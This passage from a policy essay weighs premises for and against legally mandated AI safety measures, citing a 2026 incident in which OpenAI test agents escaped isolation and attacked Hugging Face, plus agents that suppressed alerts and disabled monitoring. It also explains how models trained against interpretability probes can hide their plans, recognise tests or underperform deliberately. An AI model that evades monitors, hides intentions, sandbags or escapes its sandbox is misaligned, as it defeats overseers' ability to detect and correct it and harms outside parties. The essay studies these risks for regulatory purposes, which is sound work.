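Companies' public accounts of incidents may be as incomplete as their system cards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of losing control.

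The public could not have seen the warning signs either. In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI published these facts on 26 August, almost six weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

Still, OpenAI did publish them, in a detailed technical report that made the company look bad. California's complaint draws on OpenAI's publications, including a report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This is a good argument that disclosure can work. But much of the disclosure came only after the victim had gone public, and California's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI when he filed a complaint containing the figure of 80. A stricter reporting duty would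 help, but someone outside the company would still have to check that the list of incidents was complete.

### Premise 3: competition leads to too little assurance

In economics, an external cost is one that falls on people outside a transaction. OpenAI stood to benefit from knowing what its models could do, while Hugging Face had to clean up after the test. A company that doesn't pay for the harm it causes will usually spend less on preventing it than it would if it had to pay.

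Competition makes this worse. Suppose developers A and B each spend $1 billion a year on computing and each make a profit of $1 billion before paying for monitoring or incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing costs. At that rate, monitoring would cost each developer $200 million a year.

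Without monitoring, a developer has a 10% chance of a serious incident each year. With it, the chance is 2%. An incident costs the developer $500 million and outsiders $5 billion. If only one developer monitors, the other releases better models sooner and takes $300 million of profit from it. The expected results, in millions of dollars, are:

| | A's profit | B's profit | Harm to outsiders | Net total |
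|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both monitor | 790 | 790 | 200 | 1,380 |
| Only A monitors | 490 | 1,250 | 600 | 1,140 |
| Neither monitors | 950 | 950 | 1,000 | 900 |

Whatever B does, A makes $460 million more by not monitoring, and the same is true for B. So neither monitors, although society as a whole would be $480 million better off if both did.

Full liability, which would make developers pay for all the harm they cause, is an alternative to a mandate, but it would not always be enough to make them monitor. Under full liability, each developer would earn $690 million if both monitored and $450 million if neither did. But a developer that skipped monitoring while its rival monitored would earn $750 million, so both would still be tempted to skip it. Each would be better off under a rule that bound them both, which is one reason a company might sincerely ask for regulation. If the competitive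 advantage from skipping monitoring were worth less than $240 million, full liability would be enough by itself.

Liability is weaker in practice than in the example. A catastrophe could cost more than a developer can pay, and a victim has to prove who caused the harm. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, plus restitution and the surrender of profits. The profits could matter much more than the penalties, but only if the state can show which profits came from the alleged violations.

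The numbers in the example are invented, and real developers do pay for safety. After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, put its largest frontier training run on hold and required the new monitoring for its most capable training runs. It also has a commercial reason to be careful, since few businesses would want an agent that might attack another company.

The timing, however, supports the premise. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had previously closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads", and The Next Web reports that it had never monitored the model that escaped. Reputation gives a company much more reason to prevent failures the public will hear about than failures it can keep quiet. It is therefore fairly clear that companies have an incentive to underspend on prevention, but nobody knows how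 much they underspend, because nobody knows how likely failures really are.

### Premise 4: voluntary practice does not close the gap

Most of the security promises in the 2023 commitments could not be checked, and METR's later reviews of Anthropic depended on the company's consent. The investigation of the break-in shows how that dependence can affect an evaluator's work.

OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate. The earlier incidents during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response were out of scope. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have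 had less reason to worry about future invitations.

OpenAI also deserves credit for going further than it had first agreed. METR's team was due to spend two days at the company, but OpenAI invited it back twice, partly to fill gaps METR had found in the data, and shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

A law can set a minimum that applies even to developers that refuse to volunteer. Compulsion might make companies less forthcoming, but the law need not forbid them to offer more. Even OpenAI accepts, in its blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), that voluntary commitments and company policies are not enough. Under voluntary review, a developer can withdraw its consent when an investigation would matter most. Voluntary review is improving quickly, however, so the gap between it and mandatory review may narrow.

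### Premise 5: a legal duty would close it

California already had a frontier AI law, SB 53, in July 2026, but it did not prevent the break-in. In the state's view, the law did not even require OpenAI to report it. When California sued, it relied on its general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. Defenders of the fifth premise therefore have to explain why a different law would work better.

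One explanation is that SB 53 mostly holds companies to plans they write themselves. Within about six weeks of the break-in, OpenAI announced measures that included stronger isolation for tests, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring, so it could have complied with a law that required tests of hacking ability to be isolated and monitored. Such a law would have needed an inspector to check the isolation, because OpenAI believed its test environments were isolated. The agents first left a message in the shared service on 12 May, two months before the attack, so a competent inspection in June could have found it.

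Some advocates go further and argue that a demanding standard can push companies to develop the science needed to meet it, an approach known as technology-forcing. On this view, immature tools are a reason to regulate, because companies will improve them much faster if they cannot release a model without using them. Advocates often cite aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where regulators demanded evidence of safety before the science was mature.

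#### The car-emission limits of 1970

The classic test is the 1970 amendments to the US Clean Air Act. The amendments required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. No manufacturer could yet mass-produce such a car. For each car sold that broke the limits, the company faced a penalty of up to $10,000, which was more than most cars cost.

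The law worked, though more slowly than Congress intended. Most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, which break down pollutants in the exhaust, but the government repeatedly postponed the full limits. The original limits took effect for hydrocarbons with 1980 models, for carbon monoxide with 1981 models, and for nitrogen oxides only in the mid-1990s.

Congress was asking for technology that did not exist in a usable form, but engineers already knew how to measure a car's emissions. They could run the car through a standard driving cycle on rollers, collect the exhaust and weigh the pollutants. The hydrocarbon limit was 0.41 grams a mile. Honda soon had an engine that met the 1975 limits without a catalytic converter, and any manufacturer that claimed the limits were impossible had to explain Honda's results.

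Companies can game even a precise measurement. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise the official test and reduce their emissions during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

#### Whether the three families of tools have a target

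**Control** comes closest to meeting the conditions of 1970. A regulator can already measure outcomes such as how long a company takes to stop its agents. For example, OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym runs on 19 July, 22 days after the June alert. A law could set a maximum time for responding to a realistic planted alert and lower that limit every year, even if no company could yet meet the final one. Companies would have a reason to invent faster monitoring, and the regulator could tell whether they had succeeded.

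Evaluation has a measurable target for showing that a model has a dangerous capability, but not for showing that it lacks one. If the law limited bad behaviour in tests, a model could pass by behaving well only when tested, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cut emissions during emissions tests. This would be harder to prevent in models because they can learn to recognise a test without anyone programming them to.

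The law could instead set a target for the quality of a developer's testing. Outside evaluators could test the same model on secret tasks, with a fixed budget, and the developer would fail if the model performed much better in their tests than the developer had reported. For example, if a developer reported that its model solved 20% of a class of hacking tasks and outside evaluators got it to solve 45%, that would show that the developer had tested badly. This would force better testing without requiring anyone to prove that a capability is absent. It would not detect a model that deliberately underperforms for both teams.

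**Interpretability** has no such target. The nearest candidate is the share of planted flaws that a method finds, but a strict legal target based on it could make developers very good at finding planted flaws and little else. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan (2026) similarly argues that a duty to monitor recursive self-improvement, which the field can't yet define, cannot bind anyone until there is a way to measure it.

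Legal pressure might also produce the measurements, as supporters of technology-forcing can argue, but companies would have an incentive to propose ones that their existing methods do well on. It would be safer for a government to pay independent researchers to develop the measurements first, and to set a legal limit once outsiders had shown that good scores predict success on flaws nobody planted. The example of 1970 therefore supports setting demanding targets for control and for some parts of evaluation, but not yet for interpretability.

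### Who wants a mandate, and how far they would go

Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that makes any of these worse. They would publish the results and certify each year that they had followed their safety frameworks. Within six months of enactment, they would have to start engaging at least one independent evaluator.

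The security duties would cover the whole development environment, not only model weights. Developers would regularly attack their own defences, including from the position of a malicious insider, and tell a government agency what kinds of weaknesses they found and whether they had fixed them.

Anthropic also wants some way to block or deter dangerous releases, but it offers governments a range of options. An agency could fine a developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. One proposed protection against overreach would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or a finding of significant risk. The agency then could not act on its own view of the risk if a qualified evaluator with enough time and access wrongly cleared a dangerous model. Amodei's accompanying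 essay was more forceful. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* quotes him as writing that the release of models that fail high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed".

OpenAI's June blueprint would require large developers to undergo an annual audit of whether they followed their safety frameworks and other legal requirements. Certified organisations would also periodically assess the most capable developers, including their internal deployments and monitoring. Once CAISI, the federal testing centre, had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before release.

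CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Khan points out that the requirement would be weakest when the agency was most overloaded, and suggests that a missed deadline could trigger a limited extension instead. OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Anthropic would accept that only if the federal law were at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework, and only for the specific functions the federal law took over.

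OpenAI became more insistent after the break-in. In September, writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also asked for evaluation "gates" before deployment. These would go further than the June blueprint only if someone had the power to block deployment. Days later, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits, though CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that it supports only parts of the bill.

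The two companies' support suggests that they could afford to comply. It is weaker evidence that the rules would serve the public, because a large company may benefit from rules that smaller competitors struggle to afford.

**Civil-society groups** want companies to have less control over the rules. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute, asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They also asked for closer examination of models before both internal and external deployment, and opposed replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

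Academic supporters hold a wider range of positions. Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 that voluntary standards were unlikely to be enough, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has supported registering and licensing frontier development. Licensing would let officials refuse permission for development, a power they would not have under OpenAI's blueprint.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the twenty organisations all want the law to require evaluation. The two companies also want it to require some security or control measures, or outside assessment of them. None of these proposals would require a developer to use interpretability.

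## The arguments against a mandate

Most objections to a mandate apply mainly to some tools and some kinds of duty. One of the earliest is that the science is not yet mature enough. Anthropic's chief executive, the best-known advocate of this objection, now supports mandatory testing.

### Immature science

In April 2025 Amodei opposed any legal requirement to examine a model's internals. He wrote the practice was so undeveloped that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". His company, Anthropic, was cautious about other safety laws for a similar reason, and described its proposal for a federal transparency law as an attempt to avoid locking in technical approaches that might not make sense later.

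By June 2026, Amodei wanted much more than transparency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block releases. He explained that in 2023 and 2024 the dangers were foreseeable, but their exact form and how to test for them were not, so a law written then could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He cited the Collingridge dilemma, that people often can't anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He saw transparency as a way to collect evidence in the meantime. Claude Mythos Preview was the main reason he decided the evidence had arrived. He considers its hacking ability proof that models now matter strategically.

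So his view of evaluation changed along with his assessment of the danger. He did not argue that interpretability had matured, and the legislative framework that his company, Anthropic, published with the essay never mentions it. Anthropic acknowledges in the framework that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist" but would still require developers to use evaluators.

It makes sense to require evaluation but not yet interpretability, although the methods for both are still developing. Even an immature hacking test can show that a model is dangerous, while an immature search of the model's internals that finds nothing shows very little.

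Khan's critique of OpenAI's blueprint extends the objection to evaluation. Khan argues that severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits all rely on methods that do not yet exist, so the blueprint is a sequence of steps with prerequisites it does not state. This is too pessimistic about tests of hacking ability, but it is a good argument for phasing duties in. A legislature could first require developers to report their methods, then require audits, and set pass marks only when evaluators agree on how to measure the results.

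People discussing drafts of the EU's Code of Practice in 2025 also had a legal reason for leaving interpretability out. The Code was supposed to be about outcomes, and it covered evaluations mainly because the AI Act requires them. On this view, the Code could not prescribe interpretability, and probably shouldn't have anyway, since the techniques weren't good enough. The legal argument could weaken if most leading developers began to examine activations routinely, because the AI Office could then argue that an evaluation without this step no longer met the Act's state-of-the-art requirement.

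Dean Ball doubts that waiting will be enough. In Hyperdimensional, he quotes the scientist Stephen Wolfram, who argues that machine learning is powerful partly because it can find solutions that nobody can understand. If Wolfram is right, a law requiring models to be fully understandable would also make them weaker. But this argument does not apply to a law requiring developers to examine models after training, because that would not restrict what the models can learn.

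### Training to pass the test

If a model must pass a legal test before release, its developer has a strong incentive to train it to pass. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for improving it. Evaluators can reduce the problem in tests of behaviour by keeping their tasks secret. The problem is worse for interpretability tests, because training can change the internal signals they rely on.

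Suppose a law requires a coding agent to score below some limit on a probe that detects plans to misuse passwords. The probe's score *s* is a weighted sum of the agent's activations. The simplest way to comply is to add the score to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = task loss + λ*s*

where λ sets how heavily a high score counts. Training can now lower *s* in two ways. The agent can stop planning to misuse passwords, or it can keep planning to and represent the plan differently, so that the weighted sum stays low. The training program cannot tell the difference, because both lower *s*. If using the password also helps the agent finish its tasks, the second way gives a lower total loss, so training will tend to favour it.

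The agent may not find it difficult to hide its plan, because the probe reads only one combination of thousands of activations and the agent can carry the same information in other combinations. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers saw a model do the equivalent in its written reasoning. When they penalised it for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to leave the intention out and often went on cheating.

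Training against a probe can make it much less useful as an independent check. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. An assessor who initially puts the chance that a model is deceptive at 10% should lower it to about 0.6% after a clean result. If training against the probe leaves it catching only 10% of deceptive models and flagging 1% of honest ones, the assessor should lower the estimate only to about 9%. The regulator would see fewer alarms than before and might conclude that models had become more honest.

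Keeping detectors secret helps, but a developer could still submit version after version until one passed. A law that used such tests would therefore have to limit resubmissions and forbid developers to train against the evaluators' detectors. Developers would have much less reason to game the tests if there were no pass mark, which is a good reason to prefer disclosure and outside access for interpretability.

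Gaming is less of a problem for control. A developer that restricts an agent's permissions only to pass an inspection has still restricted them. If the law sets a minimum detection rate for monitors, the regulator wants developers to train the monitor to catch more planted attacks, as long as the attacks are varied and realistic. Training the agent until the monitor stops flagging it would defeat the purpose, so the law has to distinguish between these two kinds of training.

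### Paperwork and false confidence

Companies can also meet the wording of a rule while avoiding its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) calls this "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion, and explains why the EU's AI Act may encourage it. Complying is expensive, so companies have a reason to avoid as many of the requirements as they can, and heavy fines give them a reason to appear to comply. Raising the fines would not necessarily help, because it would also make appearing to comply more valuable.

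SB 53 has a related weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that it is legally unclear when a developer has violated its own framework. If a framework promises "appropriate" monitoring of internal agents, the state would have to prove that the monitoring was inappropriate. Company lawyers will therefore recommend vague wording.

Even an accurate certificate could do harm if people relax because of it. Suppose a coding agent misuses credentials in 100 of every million tasks, and its customers' own checks catch 80% of the cases, so 20 get through. A new law then halves the misuse rate to 50 per million, but customers who see the certificate check less and catch only half the cases. Now 25 get through, which is more than before the law even though the agent is safer.

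Nobody knows how much customers would relax, and the same objection applies to voluntary certificates. Legislators can reduce the risk by limiting each certificate to a named model version, set of tests and set of conditions. As another protection, Anthropic proposes that complying with a federal regime should not give a company immunity or a presumption against liability under state law. A developer could still lose a lawsuit over an agent that had passed every required test, so it would have a reason to keep looking for problems.

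### What compliance costs

The most commonly cited compliance cost figures come from other kinds of regulation. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats a 2021 estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, and cites a later estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of system. The first estimate predates the Act's final text and its rules for foundation models, so it cannot show what a frontier developer would pay. The second would be less than 0.5% of the cost of a model that took $100 million to develop.

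California's state economists assumed that a privacy risk assessment under the state's privacy law would take each business 120 hours in the first year, at a blended rate of $56.40 an hour, according to AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*. That is about $6,800 per business, or $354 million if all 52,326 covered businesses had to do one. A small duty becomes expensive in total when it applies to many businesses. A frontier law that covered ten companies could require work costing a thousand times as much per company and still cost $68 million in total.

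Fixed compliance costs, unlike costs that grow with the business, weigh most heavily on small developers. Suppose reports, audits and the staff to manage them cost a developer $5 million a year. That is 0.025% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 25% for one that earns $20 million. A revenue threshold answers this objection well. At a threshold of $500 million, the same cost would be at most 1% of revenue for any company covered. New York's legislators agreed to replace their law's original thresholds, based on the cost of computing, with one of $500 million in revenue, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

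This answer is weaker for control measures, which can cost far more. OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to its computing costs. If a company with $600 million in revenue spent $400 million on computing, a duty to match that monitoring would cost it $80 million a year, or 13% of revenue. A competitor just below the threshold would pay nothing, so it would have a strong incentive to stay there. Legislators could avoid this jump in costs by phasing the duty in as a company grows, or by applying it only to the riskiest internal work.

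A mandate could cost a large developer a lot of money if it delays a release. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) cites a report that put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at $65 billion in August 2026, or about $178 million a day. If a new model would raise revenue by 5%, a 30-day wait for approval would cost about $267 million. This objection is therefore strongest against requiring approval before release. It is weak against audits that examine the company throughout the year, because those need not delay any particular model.

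Some opponents would regulate uses of AI instead of its developers, so that developers could experiment freely. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that such laws can be just as burdensome, and often more so, because every company that uses a model has to comply, and the cost may deter some from adopting AI. A law limited to uses would also barely apply to the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a developer's own test.

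A patchwork of state laws would add to the cost of compliance. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes replacing such a patchwork as a stated aim of the US government. This is an argument about which government should act, and it doesn't rule out a single national mandate.

### Open-weight developers

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of its control over the model. Anyone can copy the weights, run them privately and train the safeguards out. The developer cannot monitor those users, shut their copies down or withdraw the model if someone discovers a new danger.

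A rule written for companies that sell access to their models could ban open release without mentioning it. Suppose a law requires every developer to monitor use for signs of a biological attack. A company that runs its model on its own servers can comply, but one that publishes the weights cannot, whatever it spends. Exempting small companies would not solve this, because some companies that publish weights are very large and others may outgrow the exemption.

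The law could instead require every model to be acceptably safe in the form in which it is released. Evaluators would test an open model without its safeguards, since users could remove them. Weaker open models could pass. A highly capable model might fail in open form but pass behind a company's filters and monitoring. Critics may reasonably dislike that result, but it would reflect an actual difference in risk.

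Kahn reports that Amodei favours rules that leave room for open-weight models and address the specific risks they bring. Amodei also argues that open models only partly prevent a concentration of power, since people still need expensive computing to train and run them. That is true, but open models also help researchers, who used them for much of the recent work on neurons because outsiders can examine their internals freely. A law that discouraged open releases could slow the development of the interpretability methods that regulators hope to use later. Requiring one evaluation before release would do less damage than imposing continuing duties that the developer has no way to perform.

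### Capture and political control

David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI czar, accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. He thinks the company uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, eliminating competition from start-ups and open models. He calls the proposed agency "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers, and expects long queues for testing and approval. He also objects more broadly that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize".

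A mandate could favor established developers even if everyone involved meant well. A new agency would need specialists, many of whom would come from the companies it regulates and would tend to treat those companies' methods as normal. An established developer could satisfy them by carrying on as before, while a newcomer with an unfamiliar method would have to persuade them that it worked. Officials would also be blamed for approving a model that caused a disaster, but not for a useful model that never appeared, so they would probably ask for more evidence each year. The largest companies could most easily supply it.

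Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, with exemptions based on revenue, spending on training or a model's capabilities. These exemptions answer the claim that start-ups would have to comply from their first day, but officials could still favour established methods once a newcomer grows large enough to be covered.

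Kahn defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. But opening a restaurant is fairly cheap, so the comparison gives little reassurance about an industry with so few leading companies. A better defense is that these companies already spend billions of dollars a year on computing, so $5 million for audits would hardly affect who can compete. The power to refuse a release, however, could affect competition a great deal.

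Capture can also make laws too weak. CSIS found that by June 2026 the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that matched industry practice had become law. Legislators may have had good reasons for starting modestly, so this does not prove capture. Still, companies have less reason to resist a rule that requires what they already do, and the public gains less from it.

Political misuse is a more serious worry than the cost of paperwork. A government that could block releases might use a safety review to punish a company that criticised it, or to make a model's answers more favourable to the government. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and Kahn cites a report that this helped prompt the British government to study the consequences of losing access to American models. The restriction does not show that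 the administration acted in bad faith, but it was imposed before Congress had passed any of the frontier AI bills, so rejecting a mandate would not remove the danger.

A well-drafted statute could limit such powers. Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to ask a court for any remedy, and that temporary orders against imminent catastrophic risks would lapse unless a court upheld them. The agency would have to treat models of equivalent capability alike, and companies could challenge its decisions through a fast appeal. These protections would make an openly political ban difficult, but they would be less effective against selective delay, because officials could examine one company's paperwork much more closely than another's. Fixed deadlines and published reasons for decisions would make such delay easier to detect.

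The objection applies to any tool if a release depends on the result, but it is strongest where officials must use judgement. They could hide a political decision much more easily in an assessment of a model's internals, which few outsiders could check, than in a test of whether agents can alter their own logs.

### Compelled speech in the United States

The First Amendment limits when American governments can require companies to publish information, because it protects companies' speech as well as people's. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts may apply.

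| Test | When courts apply it | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law fails |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Uncertain |
| *Zauderer* review | Purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unduly burdensome | The law survives |

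Courts used to apply the most lenient test to most factual disclosures by businesses. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a California law about notices in crisis pregnancy centres and gave new weight to the requirement that such disclosures be "uncontroversial". In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked two of the state's reporting laws under strict scrutiny, the most demanding test. One made social media companies report on how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation. The other made online services assess the risks their products posed to children.

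The first major test for AI concerns training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used, and Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued to block it. In March 2026 a district judge refused to block the law. In a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he reasoned that the disclosure is commercial speech because the law gives people in the market for AI models information about actual or potential transactions. But he applied the intermediate test instead of the lenient one, and thought the company might still win later.

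The company appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling in its favour could endanger SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group supporting California, expects the courts to lean towards the state.

A climate case may be a better guide to how courts would treat AI risk reports. On 9 November 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two California disclosure laws. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the panel let the state require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, because these are facts relevant to capital transactions. It found that the state probably could not require them to report emissions from their suppliers and customers, or to publish assessments of their climate-related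 financial risks.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the risk assessments required companies to predict uncertain future events and judge how climate change should influence their plans. The panel held that this compelled companies to express value-laden opinions on a politically contested subject, within a framework the state had prescribed.

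By analogy, a law could probably require a developer to publish which model version it tested, how many runs it started and whether the safeguards were on, which are facts about its own work. A duty to publish an estimate of catastrophic risk is more vulnerable to a legal challenge, because it requires a prediction, often about what strangers will do with the model. But a risk report on a product is more closely connected to a sale than a report on how the climate might affect a company's finances. SB 53 also lets each developer design its own framework, which should help the state defend the law.

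The ruling was preliminary, could change on further appeal, and doesn't bind the federal courts in New York or Illinois. It still gives legislators a reason to separate factual reports from risk judgements in the text of a law, so that a court could strike down one and leave the other.

Sending the judgements confidentially to a regulator would reduce some legal risks. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, which makes it harder for them to argue that the state has taken their property. But confidentiality may not settle the free speech question. The Ninth Circuit blocked the assessment requirement in the children's law even though companies would have given their assessments to the state on request instead of publishing them.

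The free speech objection is therefore strongest against disclosure, usually considered the lightest duty, and much weaker against rules about conduct. A requirement to isolate hacking tests or restrict agents' permissions regulates what a company does and leaves it free to say what it likes. In the climate case, the panel mentioned direct regulation of emissions as an alternative that would restrict speech less. A state that lost its power to require AI risk reports might respond with stricter rules on control. Blocking the publication of open weights could raise a separate free speech issue, since American courts have treated computer source code as speech, though a list of weights is not source code.

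### China and relocation

Sacks argues that an approval system would handicap the United States against China, which he says would not adopt the same constraints. If American companies lost their lead, the most capable models might come from developers that American regulators could not inspect, so a mandate could increase the overall danger even if it made each American model safer.

Amodei takes the concern about competition with China seriously. In his 2025 essay he wrote that if the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time, geopolitical incentives would make any slowdown "essentially impossible". He supported restricting chip exports to China so that democracies could build a lead and use part of it to get interpretability working. On that view, a lead of a year or two would let democracies impose safety requirements without falling behind.

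How much of the lead a mandate would use up depends on whether it delays public release or internal use. If a review holds each public release for 30 days while the company keeps developing its next model, customers get each model about a month later than they otherwise would, and the delay does not grow. Delays to internal use can add up across generations. Suppose each generation of models takes 90 days to develop, and a law adds a 60-day wait before a company may use a new model to build its successor. If no work on the successor could proceed during the wait, each generation would take 150 days. The company would produce about 2.4 generations a year instead of 4, and would fall further behind an unregulated competitor every year. In practice some work would continue, so the loss would be smaller.

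Competition is therefore a strong argument against long waiting periods before internal use, including the 60 to 90 days Amodei has reportedly suggested, unless China accepts similar limits. It is a weak argument against audits, incident reports and tests that run alongside development. Monitoring agents more closely takes money and computing power, but it may prevent setbacks like OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face break-in.

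Kahn points out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on data labelling and identifying AI-generated content. This weakens the claim that China leaves its developers unregulated, but it does not show that China would accept limits on catastrophic risk, because those rules mainly serve other purposes. He also observes that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but AI companies compete to sell new models every few months, and private companies did not compete to sell nuclear material in this way.

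Developers might also move to avoid a mandate, though that wouldn't exempt them from a law that applies to everyone who sells in a market, as the EU's AI Act does. They could instead withhold their products from that market. In 2024 Meta kept its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. This risk is greater for a small state than for California or the EU, because few developers could afford to lose customers there.

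Models that a company uses only internally are harder to cover. A company could train a model in a country with no such law, use it there for research and never sell it. A law that applies only to sales would not cover that model, while a law that applies where models are developed could encourage the company to move its development elsewhere. Legislators could make a company's access to their market depend on its practices everywhere, including how it uses unreleased models. Enforcing this would require the right to inspect data centres abroad, or an agreement with a government that could inspect them.
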